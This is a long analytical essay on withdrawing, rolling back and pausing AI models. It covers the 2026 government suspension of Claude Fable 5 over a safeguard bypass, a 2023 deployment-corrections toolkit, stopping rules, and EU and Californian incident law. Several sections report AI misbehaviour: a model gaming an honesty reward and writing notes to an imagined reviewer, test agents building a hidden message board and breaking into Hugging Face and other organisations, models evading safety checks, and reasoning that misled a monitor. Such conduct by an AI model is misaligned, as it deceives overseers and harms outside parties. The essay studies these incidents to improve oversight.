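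Lai suggests archives, optional access to the old model and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new one. Carrying over parts of a relationship may disappoint people, since *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026) concludes that users may think their companion is gone even if the service and its data remain available.

Notice works only if people learn from it what they will lose. OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 before its launch, but users still complained that GPT-4o had vanished without warning. The launch date gave them no reason to prepare for GPT-4o's removal.

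Whether notice is worth the delay depends on how harmful the model is. In the earlier example, a rollback prevents an average of 60 units of harm per hour. If notice would reduce the 5,000 units of distress by 30%, or 1,500, it justifies a delay of up to 25 hours. A two-week delay would allow far more harm than the notice prevented. When a model is merely old, as OpenAI described GPT-4o in 2026, the harm of each extra hour may be close to zero, and even several months' notice may be reasonable. But if a model is urging people to hurt themselves, the operator should switch it off first, then send the explanation and crisis contacts within the hour.

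## Claude Fable 5 in June 2026: a withdrawal ordered on undisclosed evidence

Luka and OpenAI decided for themselves when to withdraw a model and bring it back. Anthropic lost that choice in June 2026, when the US government barred foreign nationals from using two new Claude models. Anthropic switched both off for everyone. The government did not publish its evidence, and Anthropic thought the danger was minor, so the two sides disagreed about whether there was any harm to stop.

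Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public, with filters that block many hacking-related requests. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to trusted organisations that defend software against attack. Soon after the launch, the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards.

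The times below for 12 June come from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and a piece by Willison (2026) with the same title as Anthropic's statement. Willison ran a script to see when the model would stop answering.

| Date (Eastern time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launches both models |
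| 12 June, 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take them down, by an Anthropic source's account |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | The export control directive arrives |
| 12 June, 9:59 p.m. | Willison loses access to Fable 5 |
| 23 June | A customer sues the government |
| 26 June | The government lets some trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on both models |
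| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

### Why an order about some users became a shutdown for all

The directive required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use the models, even inside the United States. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that it did not require a general shutdown. According to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026), the letter warned of criminal and civil penalties.

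The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed foreign nationals living in the United States. Many people reach Claude through another company's software, so Anthropic may know which company sent a request but not who typed it. To block only foreign nationals, Anthropic would have needed its business customers to check their users' nationality too.

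Officials may not have minded the wider effect. One told Axios that the administration had spent hours that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model altogether.

Anthropic's older models stayed online, so most customers had a fallback. Willison's failed request returned an error directing him to Opus 4.8, an older Claude model, which people using the Claude app could pick from the menu. Companies whose software specified Fable 5 by name had more to do. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised them to find every tool that called either model, switch it to another model, and check whether their contracts or rules required a review of the substitute before use. But Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so few companies can have depended on it heavily.

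### The two positions

The government was concerned that foreign adversaries could use Fable 5 for cyberattacks. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* adds that China might have copied the model by distillation, or training another model on its answers. Nobody could have recalled such a copy. A senior White House official said that the National Security Agency had verified Amazon's findings and that export controls were "a last resort", according to We Got This Covered's summary of a Politico report. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to act. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), Sacks also said the administration had issued the order reluctantly and hoped Fable 5 would return as soon as possible.

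Anthropic replied that the letter gave no specific details of the concern and that the government had offered only spoken evidence. The company had reviewed a demonstration and considered the weakness minor, because other public models could produce the same results. Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others had tested Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a way to bypass them broadly. Anthropic also doubted that any developer could make a model that nobody can trick. Bracy writes in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that the company warned the government's standard would halt every new frontier release.

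The two sides disagree about what the government asked for. Sacks said Anthropic would not fix a known weakness. The Anthropic source said the government demanded that the company withdraw two products within 90 minutes and gave no details of the threat. Refusing to make a quick repair would be much harder to defend than refusing to withdraw a product over a threat nobody had described.

Some people also doubted the government's motives. Anthropic was already in court because the Pentagon had labeled it a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Sacks denied any connection, but outsiders had no good way to judge whether he was right because the government had not disclosed its evidence.

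### What the tests found and how access returned

Anthropic, Amazon and the government reviewed the report together while the models were offline. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, matched Fable 5's results. Even Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, could reproduce the most serious result.

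Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extremely strong.

This largely supports Anthropic's position, but it also comes from Anthropic. The government's public explanation was much shorter. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a post in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. The comparison with other models shows that weaker models could do what Amazon's researchers did, but it leaves open whether a skilled attacker could have used the same weakness to do more.

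Mythos 5 came back first. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for that model, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*, reported that Fable 5 remained blocked. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, but the government could choose who used it, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

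Four days later Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for both. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that Anthropic agreed in exchange to tell the government about malicious activity, to find and deal with security risks, and to help write standards for later models. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to powerful new models and a share of its computing power for their research.

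### What the interruption cost customers

Nobody has published a total. According to MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026), subscribers were due to have Fable 5 in their plans from 9 to 22 June and would then have to buy usage credits. They had it for less than four of those 14 days. When the model returned, Anthropic included it in their plans for another seven days, for up to half of each subscriber's weekly usage limit.

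Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers and has some Canadian developers working in Canada, said it suffered far more. In its lawsuit, it called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", arguing that AI moves too fast for a company to regain lost ground, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion had good reason to stress permanent harm, since it was asking a court to stop the order. It could still use Opus 4.8, and any competitor that relied on Fable 5 had lost it too. But competitors using another company's best model had lost nothing, so Legion may have fallen behind them.

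Organisations that defend software lost more than most because their alternatives were weaker. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban covered defenders in partner countries. The UK's AI Security Institute was still evaluating the models when it lost access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The order therefore interrupted the work of one of the few outside bodies that could have helped determine whether the threat was real.

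The restored Fable 5 also had a new filter, which Anthropic says blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. The extra blocking may have lasted until September, when TechSpot reported that the safeguards on the next version, Fable 5.1, produced fewer false positives.

### False alarms and missed alarms

The two sides disagreed about *h*, the excess harm rate in the cost rule. If attackers could get the same help from Opus 4.8, which stayed online, *h* was close to zero and removing Fable 5 prevented almost no harm. But if the weakness gave attackers the full abilities of Mythos 5, *h* could have been very large.

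Suppose, with invented numbers, that users lose 10 units a day without Fable 5, and that a real threat would cause 200 units of excess harm a day. Investigators need five days to find out whether the threat is real and to repair the model if it is.

| | The threat is real | Fable 5 is no more dangerous than other models |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw for five days | Lose 50 | Lose 50 (false alarm) |
| Leave it running for five days | Lose 1,000 (missed alarm) | Lose nothing |

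Withdrawing is the better choice if the chance of a real threat is above 50 / 1,000, or 5%. A government that followed this rule would often withdraw models that turned out to be harmless, so a false alarm doesn't prove the decision was wrong. Officials should be judged by what they knew at the time and how quickly they responded to new evidence.

Suppose officials start with a 20% chance that the threat is real, then learn that weaker models can match the reported results. That would happen 90% of the time if Fable 5 posed no special threat, but also 40% of the time if the threat were real, because researchers often demonstrate a weakness with an easy example. The probability falls to 10%, which is still high enough that the model should stay off. Experts then try to do something worse with the same weakness and fail. If they would fail 20% of the time against a real threat and 95% of the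 time otherwise, the probability falls to about 2%, which is low enough that the model should come back.

Anthropic said it already had the first of these results on 12 June. Officials were right not to rely on that result alone, since Anthropic wanted to keep selling the model. But CAISI could probably have repeated the comparison within a few days, and the further tests did not have to take 18 days.

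The table leaves out some of the damage from false alarms. CEPA argues that the order hurt cyber defenders and angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground. Amazon's report led to a worldwide shutdown, so the next company that finds a weakness in a partner's model may hesitate to tell anyone. The harm from a missed alarm is also uncertain and could be far higher than 1,000 if attackers damaged a hospital or a power grid.

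Anthropic might have done better than either choice in the table by refusing every request related to computer security for a few days and leaving the rest of Fable 5 running. At a 20% chance of a real threat, the expected harm is 40 units a day. If the restriction removed a tenth of the model's value, users would keep 9 units a day, so the restriction would be better than a shutdown if it stopped at least 78% of the harm. It may not have stopped that much, because the dispute was about whether people could get around Fable 5's filters.

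### Who should have to prove what

Anthropic chose to release the model, profits from it and knows it best, so it has a strong duty to show that its safeguards work. Two days before the order, Amodei had called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. But a company can't answer evidence it hasn't seen or prove that nobody will ever find a way around its filters.

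If the government had to prove that an attack was coming, it would usually act too late. The case for its intervention, as Loveless gives it in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, is that export controls have long covered software and other intangible technology, and that they exist to govern things like advanced AI models with both civilian and military uses.

A reasonable compromise would require stronger evidence the longer the pause lasts. A credible report would justify a pause of a few days. To extend it, the government would have to show that the weakness gives attackers something they can't get from models that remain available. Anthropic would have to show that its repair works, since it has the model and the logs.

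Someone outside the dispute should judge that evidence. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), which summarises an argument by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, notes that no independent technical standard or process existed. CAISI has the expertise, but it belongs to the department that issued the order.

Anthropic and its partners have since proposed a severity scale for such weaknesses. It would rate a weakness by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how much work an attack still takes and how easily others could find the technique. The first criterion is close to *h*. The criteria are sensible, but companies that sell models have an interest in low scores, so they shouldn't do the scoring alone.

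### Whether a withdrawal is reversible when someone else controls the restart

The withdrawal was technically easy to reverse. Anthropic still had the model and restored Fable 5 the day after the government lifted the controls. But from 12 to 30 June, Anthropic could not restore it without permission and did not know when permission would come.

This weakens the case for acting first. In the example above, a five-day withdrawal is worthwhile if the chance of a real threat is above 5%. Suppose the investigation still takes five days but the model stays off for 18, roughly as long as Fable 5 was. The last 13 days prevent no harm, and users still lose 10 units on each of them. The total loss rises to 180 units, so the withdrawal is worthwhile only if the chance of a real threat is above 18%. If there is also a 10% chance that the order lasts a year, the average length rises to about 53 days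 and the threshold to 53%. An order therefore needs much stronger evidence when it has no reliable end date.

A court could also have allowed the model to return. Mayer Brown calls the order's legal basis novel, partly because Commerce had long held that using software over the internet is not an export. But Legion's case had made little progress when the government lifted the controls a week later. Anthropic was not a party to the suit and had reason to stay on good terms with the officials who would decide when it could restart.

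Whoever decides when a withdrawn model can return can also ask for things unrelated to the original danger. A company whose best product is offline is in a poor position to refuse such requests, including ones that may be good ideas, such as early government access to future models. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already given officials a preview of Fable 5. Anthropic describes its commitments as partly a continuation of earlier work, so it is hard to tell how much the suspension influenced them.

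### What a temporary order would need

An emergency order should state its grounds. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) suggests that Commerce publish the nature of the threat, the steps needed to remove it and the likelihood that other models share it. A full public account could help attackers exploit the weakness before anyone fixes it, so the government could publish a short summary and give the details to a few people at the company and to an outside tester, all with security clearance if necessary.

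The order should also lapse on a review date, perhaps a week away, unless the government renews it with written evidence. A dangerous model could then come back because officials missed the deadline or the company stalled. A rule could pause the deadline while the company withholds access from testers. If the threat is real, a week of testing should normally produce enough evidence for a renewal.

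The conditions for restoring a withdrawn model should be measurable and concern only the stated danger. For Fable 5, the government could have required a filter that blocks the reported technique in 99% of attempts, and a fixed period in which outside testers find nothing worse than other public models already allow. Both sides would then have known on 12 June what would end the suspension. Congress could write such limits into any future shutdown power. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that two members introduced a bill with such a power, the "AI Kill Switch Act", in July.

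Finally, the order should exempt the people repairing or testing the model, as long as they work on an isolated copy. The June directive barred Anthropic's foreign employees from both models. The exemption two weeks later covered only Mythos 5, although the government's concern was about Fable 5.

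## Prepared stopping rules and what the law requires

Anthropic and the US government had only hours to argue over what should justify stopping Fable 5, and they had not agreed on the conditions for restoring it. An operator can settle most of these questions before an incident, when there is time to ask customers what they would need. It can decide who may switch a model off, which alerts must lead to a pause, and what will serve users in the meantime.

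### A toolkit from 2023

In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) proposed a plan of this kind for developers of the most capable AI models. They expected testing before release to miss some dangers, because users may later make a model more capable, for example by connecting it to new tools, and a deceptive model might behave well when it detects signs of testing. They therefore argued that developers should be able to restrict a model quickly, using whichever corrections fit the danger.

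| Correction | Examples |
|---|---|
| User limits | Block suspected misusers, or keep access only for approved users |
| Frequency limits | Cap the number of prompts an hour, or the number of users |
| Capability limits | Filter outputs, shorten the text the model can handle at once, stop customers from retraining it |
| Use limits | Ban high-stakes uses, or cut the model off from the web and other tools |
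| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, cut power to its machines, or destroy it |

The list has no separate entry for a rollback. O'Brien and colleagues worried mainly about what a model can do, and an older version may be able to do much of it too. They suggest also withdrawing earlier versions if it is unclear whether reverting would solve the problem. Destroying a model would also destroy evidence of what went wrong, so a developer would need a very good reason to delete the files rather than lock them away.

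The plan has four stages. During preparation, the developer works out what could go wrong, sets thresholds for acting and names the people who may order a correction. It also writes the possible restrictions into its contracts so that customers know it may impose them. During monitoring, staff and software look for trouble and pass serious cases to the people named in preparation. During execution, the developer restricts the model, switches customers to fallbacks and informs the authorities. During recovery, it repairs the model, tests the repair, restores service and finds the root cause. O'Brien and colleagues, like Mace, put the search for the root cause after the mitigation.

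They pay particular attention to customers whose loss of the model could endanger people, such as emergency services and energy companies. The developer should arrange a fallback for these customers in advance, such as a less capable model or a human operator. It can also put them on a list of approved users who keep access when everybody else loses it.

A prepared fallback can change whether a faulty model should be shut down. Suppose the model causes 200 units of excess harm an hour. If it is shut down, ordinary customers suffer 10 units of harm an hour and two ambulance services together suffer 300, because their dispatchers have come to rely on it. Shutting it down would therefore do more harm than the fault. But if the ambulance services can switch to an older model within minutes and suffer only 20 units an hour, a shutdown causes 30 units of harm an hour in total and is the better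 choice.

Preparing stopping rules becomes more important as a model gains customers. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days, before many businesses could depend on either. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw models that many other products rely on.

In one of their scenarios, a fictional Company C offers a powerful model through an API, with filters that have so far prevented misuse. Somebody leaks the weights of another company's model, and people use that model to write attacks that get past Company C's filters. Company C's monitors detect a surge in attacks just as people on Twitter report that the attacks work. The answers people get from Company C's model include a process for developing airborne rabies.

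The security team can't repair the filters fast enough, so Company C withdraws the model. It decides against keeping access for approved customers because attackers could use the leaked model to break into those customers' accounts. Staff help safety-critical customers first, moving them to weaker systems or human operators. The company then trains its defences against the leaked model, tests them and restores the service.

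The scenario is easier than many real incidents because the evidence arrives all at once and nobody doubts the harm. A threshold written in advance would have helped with GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 only if OpenAI had been measuring it.

### Why nobody can recall released weights

Nobody can switch off the leaked model the way Company C can switch off its own. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without sending a request to its developer, so the developer can't block a user, add a filter or restore an older version. It can remove the download page and publish a corrected model, but it can't make anyone use it. O'Brien and colleagues leave open models out of their plan because such restrictions would be "largely unenforceable".

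The people who ignore a correction are also likely to include those the developer worries about most. Suppose 100,000 people have downloaded a model and 100 of them want to use it to attack others. The developer then publishes a version that refuses to help with attacks. If 95% of the ordinary users switch and none of the attackers do, the correction reaches almost 95% of users but prevents no attacks. A correction would work much better for a fault that users dislike, such as garbled code.

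Some people use open models through hosting companies, which can withdraw a version from their own machines, but a developer can't take back weights it has published. This favours offering a new model as a hosted service first, since the developer can still publish the weights later. The argument is weaker for a well-tested model with modest abilities, because open weights also let outsiders study it and keep using it after its developer loses interest.

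The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans "nudification" tools in the EU. If users get around a system's safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures, but only those that are reasonable given how it released the system, for example as open source.

### What developers have adopted since

OpenAI now uses several of the 2023 corrections. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra refuses a wider range of risky requests from accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk. At first, only a small group of testers would get access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities. Software also checks the model's reasoning and actions and automatically stops work that may be unauthorised.

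Developers also roll back models before release. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026. The model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that didn't mention one, and it was gaming a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic returned to a copy saved before the model learned these behaviors, then changed the training tasks.

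In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems and reinstated each one only after fixing it. OpenAI paused internal use of another model after incidents in which the model got around safety checks, then built new tests from those incidents.

### OpenAI's 30-minute limit

OpenAI adopted its most specific stopping rule after its test models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The company had missed earlier chances to stop the models. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), except for the June alert, which comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

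| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An AI agent leaves a note for other agents in an internal store of software packages |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using this improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity |
| 4 July | Heavy use by agents knocks the store out of service |
| 5 to 8 July | Security staff close one route of attack, remove exposed credentials and rebuild the store |
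| 8 July | With tests running again, agents regain internet access and rebuild the message board |
| 11 July | Agents run their own commands on Hugging Face's machines |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the tests |

The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that the alert of 27 June did not stop the tests. Two weeks later the agents were inside Hugging Face. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run, so the old rules presumably allowed tests to continue while an alert was unresolved.

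OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out the new rule on 18 August. Software inspects the model's internal activity as it writes each token and passes suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If a model has probably broken through a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

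This puts a time limit on diagnosis. It also shifts the burden of proof, because staff no longer need evidence of real danger to stop a run but do need evidence of a false alarm to keep it going. A person still has to order the pause, though OpenAI describes fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases as its eventual goal.

The monitoring covers all tool use by Astra, as well as training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. OpenAI says its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. If staff had then followed a 30-minute limit, they would have stopped the models before the breach.

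The system can still miss faults, and a time limit doesn't help when a fault never causes an alert. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research showing that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what actually drives its behavior.

### False alarms and longer limits

Pausing at every alert would interrupt a lot of legitimate work. Suppose nine in ten alerts are false, staff can clear 80% of the false ones within 30 minutes, and each needless pause causes a loss of 300 units. If staff pause immediately at every alert, the average loss from needless pauses is 0.9 × 300 = 270 units per alert.

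If staff allow 30 minutes for checking, they needlessly pause after only 18% of alerts, at an average cost of 54. But a real fault then runs half an hour longer. If it does *h* units of harm an hour, this adds an average of 0.1 × 0.5 × *h*. The table leaves out the cost of pausing for real alerts, which is the same under both rules.

| Harm per hour if the alert is real | Average cost of pausing at once | Average cost of a 30-minute limit |
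|---|---|---|
| 50 | 270 | 56.5 |
| 1,000 | 270 | 104 |
| 10,000 | 270 | 554 |

The 30-minute limit is better if a real fault does less than 4,320 units of harm an hour. Above that, staff should pause first and check afterwards.

One reason not to keep extending the limit is that an alert staff have failed to clear is more likely to be real than a new one. In this example, the probability rises from 10% to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.18), or about 36%. If a real fault does 1,000 units of harm an hour, each further hour of waiting adds 357 units of harm on average. Avoiding a needless pause prevents at most 0.64 × 300, or about 193 units. Even a check certain to settle the question is therefore worth waiting for only if it finishes within another 32 minutes. If a real fault does only 50 units of harm an hour, the check could take nearly 11 hours.

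A single time limit therefore can't suit every alert. An operator might allow a day to investigate wordy answers, half an hour for an agent behaving strangely inside a closed test, and no time for one copying passwords from another company, because that harm is hard to undo.

The limit should also depend on the loss a pause causes, which is far smaller for one user's task than for a large training run. If a needless pause caused a loss of 3 units instead of 300, waiting would be worthwhile only if the harm was below about 43 units an hour. So it is reasonable for OpenAI to stop suspicious tasks automatically in its products but give staff half an hour before they pause a training run.

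The mistakes still disrupt customers' work. OpenAI warns that the monitor may stop legitimate work, including long tasks that have little to do with computer security. In ChatGPT and Codex, users may get a chance to review the action and continue, but a task running through the API stops. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* says a flag means somebody should review the agent's actions, not that the user or the agent has done anything wrong.

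Frequent false alarms can also make staff careless. Anthropic found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some warnings about faulty training tasks as false positives, which kept those tasks in use for longer. A researcher who would lose a day's work by acting on an alert has a reason to dismiss it. An operator can reduce this problem by having someone outside the project make the decision and by rechecking a sample of dismissed alerts.

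### Anthropic's halt and search

After OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach on 21 July 2026, Anthropic checked whether its own models had done anything similar. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review began on 23 July. Staff found records suggesting that Claude might have reached the internet during tests that should have been offline, and Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. The next day, it identified three break-ins at outside organisations. Anthropic had stopped the tests before it knew exactly what had happened or why.

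Stopping was fairly easy to justify. No customer depended on the tests, and in another run a model could have broken into another company. A long halt would still have been bad for safety, because Anthropic uses these tests to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. The halt came late, as the earliest of the three incidents dated from April. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had noticed the intrusion.

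The first search used AI agents to look through the records of 141,006 test runs, but it missed some runs with internet access. Anthropic found these in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. They included a fourth incident, from January 2026.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

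That is reassuring, but four incidents are too few to test a search method well. A method that caught only 70% of such incidents would still find all four about 24% of the time. Anthropic had also studied these incidents before it designed the wider search, so the search may have been better at finding similar cases than unfamiliar ones.

Anthropic's explanation changed too. In July it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure, because a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet and Claude had believed it was in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It searched Claude Mythos 5's training for the source of the biased reasoning but found no single root cause. If Anthropic had required a diagnosis before restarting, it could have restarted in July on an explanation it later revised, or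 still been waiting in September.

### Conditions for restarting

Anthropic instead restarted testing once certain safeguards were in place. For its internal cybersecurity tests, it added a filter that blocks a model's attempt to escape or reach the internet, ends the task and alerts a human. It also checked recent transcripts for escapes and moved high-risk tests to better-isolated machines. The internal tests were running again by 31 August.

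Outside testers had to commit to further precautions before their tests resumed:

- The test has no internet access by default, and the tester verifies this before every evaluation.
- The tester first has the model try to escape, under close human supervision.
- The tester confirms that the task has a solution, because agents facing an impossible task often look for answers elsewhere.
- The prompt tells the model not to use the internet, instead of telling it that it has no internet access.
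- A monitor ends the run if the model goes outside the permitted scope.

Anthropic brought training back in stages. It had paused higher-risk tasks for several weeks and had resumed most of them by 31 August. Others still needed a manual review or an improved filter.

These conditions rely heavily on containment because the models' behaviour had improved only partly. When Anthropic recreated one of the incidents in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic found that its new blocking filter reliably catches this behaviour. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led the monitor to classify the targets as simulated. An operator should therefore require more than one kind of safeguard before restarting.

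OpenAI also paused its largest training run pending new safety and security requirements, and restarted it on 28 August. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports the view of Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, that a company should pause until it meets a safety standard, not for a fixed time. That approach suits a voluntary pause because the company already has strong reasons to restart. An expiry date makes more sense for a pause ordered by a government, which loses less from a delay. A company that sets its own standard can still lower it under pressure, so somebody outside should check whether the company has met the standard.

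### Duties to correct and report

The European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed legal duties, but some of the most relevant ones don't apply yet.

| Duty | Whom it covers | Starting date |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective action (Article 20) | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems built into certain products |
| Incident reporting (Article 73) | Providers of high-risk systems | Originally August 2026, but probably no practical effect before December 2027 |
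| Incident reporting (Article 55) | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Incident reporting (California's SB 53) | Developers of the largest models | 1 January 2026 |

Article 20 concerns "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education, border control or critical infrastructure. A provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, even if the cause is not yet known. If the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, the provider must also inform the authorities and immediately investigate the cause, while taking the corrective action.

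European lawmakers postponed this duty in July 2026. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for systems in products such as lifts and toys. The amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu also allows the European Commission to limit the duty for some products if other safety laws protect people equally well.

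Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health and violations of fundamental rights. According to Jones Walker (2025), the deadline is between two and fifteen days, depending on the incident. A provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later, so it must meet the deadline even if it hasn't finished diagnosing the failure.

The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) gave August 2026 as the starting date for Article 73. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes a postponement of sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which does not include Article 73, in the ninth chapter. But the postponed rules include those that define a high-risk system. Article 73 may therefore already formally apply but cover no systems until December 2027.

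Most general chatbots aren't high-risk systems in this sense. The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), says Article 55 sets a separate duty for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Their providers must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures without undue delay. The Next Web notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that did most of the hacking at Hugging Face, because OpenAI used it only internally.

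California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The narrow definition covers deaths and injuries from a loss of control or from stolen weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls. The developer must describe the incident and explain why it qualifies, but need not give a cause.

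Large developers must also publish and follow a framework that covers how they respond to such incidents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) is meant to show how the company's practices fit California's law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

SB 53 does not require a developer to withdraw or revert a model after an incident. It would almost certainly not have covered GPT-4o's flattery or Claude's coding faults, so the companies would still have decided for themselves whether to revert.

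### Reverting without losing the evidence

Article 73(6) could seem to hinder a quick rollback. It requires the provider to investigate a serious incident without delay. But under the text in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IX*, the investigation must not involve "altering the AI system concerned" in a way that may affect later study of the causes, unless the provider has first told the authorities.

This conflicts with Article 20 less than it appears to. The restriction applies to investigations, and a rollback carried out only to stop harm is a corrective action. The distinction isn't always clear, though, because an operator who reverts a change partly to see whether the harm stops is also running a test. The restriction also covers only alterations that may affect later study, and if the operator has saved the faulty system completely, engineers can still examine it after the rollback. The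 provider has to inform the authorities but doesn't have to wait for their permission. Probably no court has tested this reading yet, so a careful operator would save the evidence and send the notice before reverting.

Consider a hypothetical hospital tool that decides which emergency patients doctors should see first. After an update it starts ranking stroke patients too low. The operator could proceed as follows:

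1. Stop sending patients to the tool and have nurses rank them. This ends the harm without changing any of the tool's files.
2. Lock the weights, system prompt, filter settings and build of the serving code so that nobody can delete or edit them, and record a digital fingerprint of each file.
3. Save the logs, including the full text the model received, the answers it gave and which machine handled each request. Copy any user memory as well.
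4. Tell the authority what happened, what the operator has saved and what it is about to change.
5. Restore the older version, check it on recent cases and record the time of the switch.
6. Look for the cause on a private copy of the faulty version.

With a prepared procedure, steps 2 to 4 might take 15 minutes, because the weights already exist as files and staff mainly have to prevent their deletion. If there were no nurses to take over and the fault caused 100 units of harm an hour, those 15 minutes would add 25 units. That is a small amount of harm to accept for evidence that could shorten the investigation by days. But Knight Capital lost an average of about $10 million a minute, so the same 15 minutes would have cost it about $150 million. An operator facing harm on that scale should disconnect the system before copying anything.

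Disconnecting a system can still destroy some evidence. Restarting a machine erases the data in its memory. Engineers can take one affected machine out of service without restarting it and copy its memory before repairing it. This might also preserve a fault that appears only on that machine.

OpenAI's repair in July 2026 shows what can happen when staff skip this step. When they rebuilt the software store, they erased the agents' message board before the response leaders understood its importance. The tests resumed, and the agents built another board. If staff had first copied the store and read the messages, they might not have resumed the tests. OpenAI could later reconstruct much of what happened because it still had the models' transcripts. After the breach, it also quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible.

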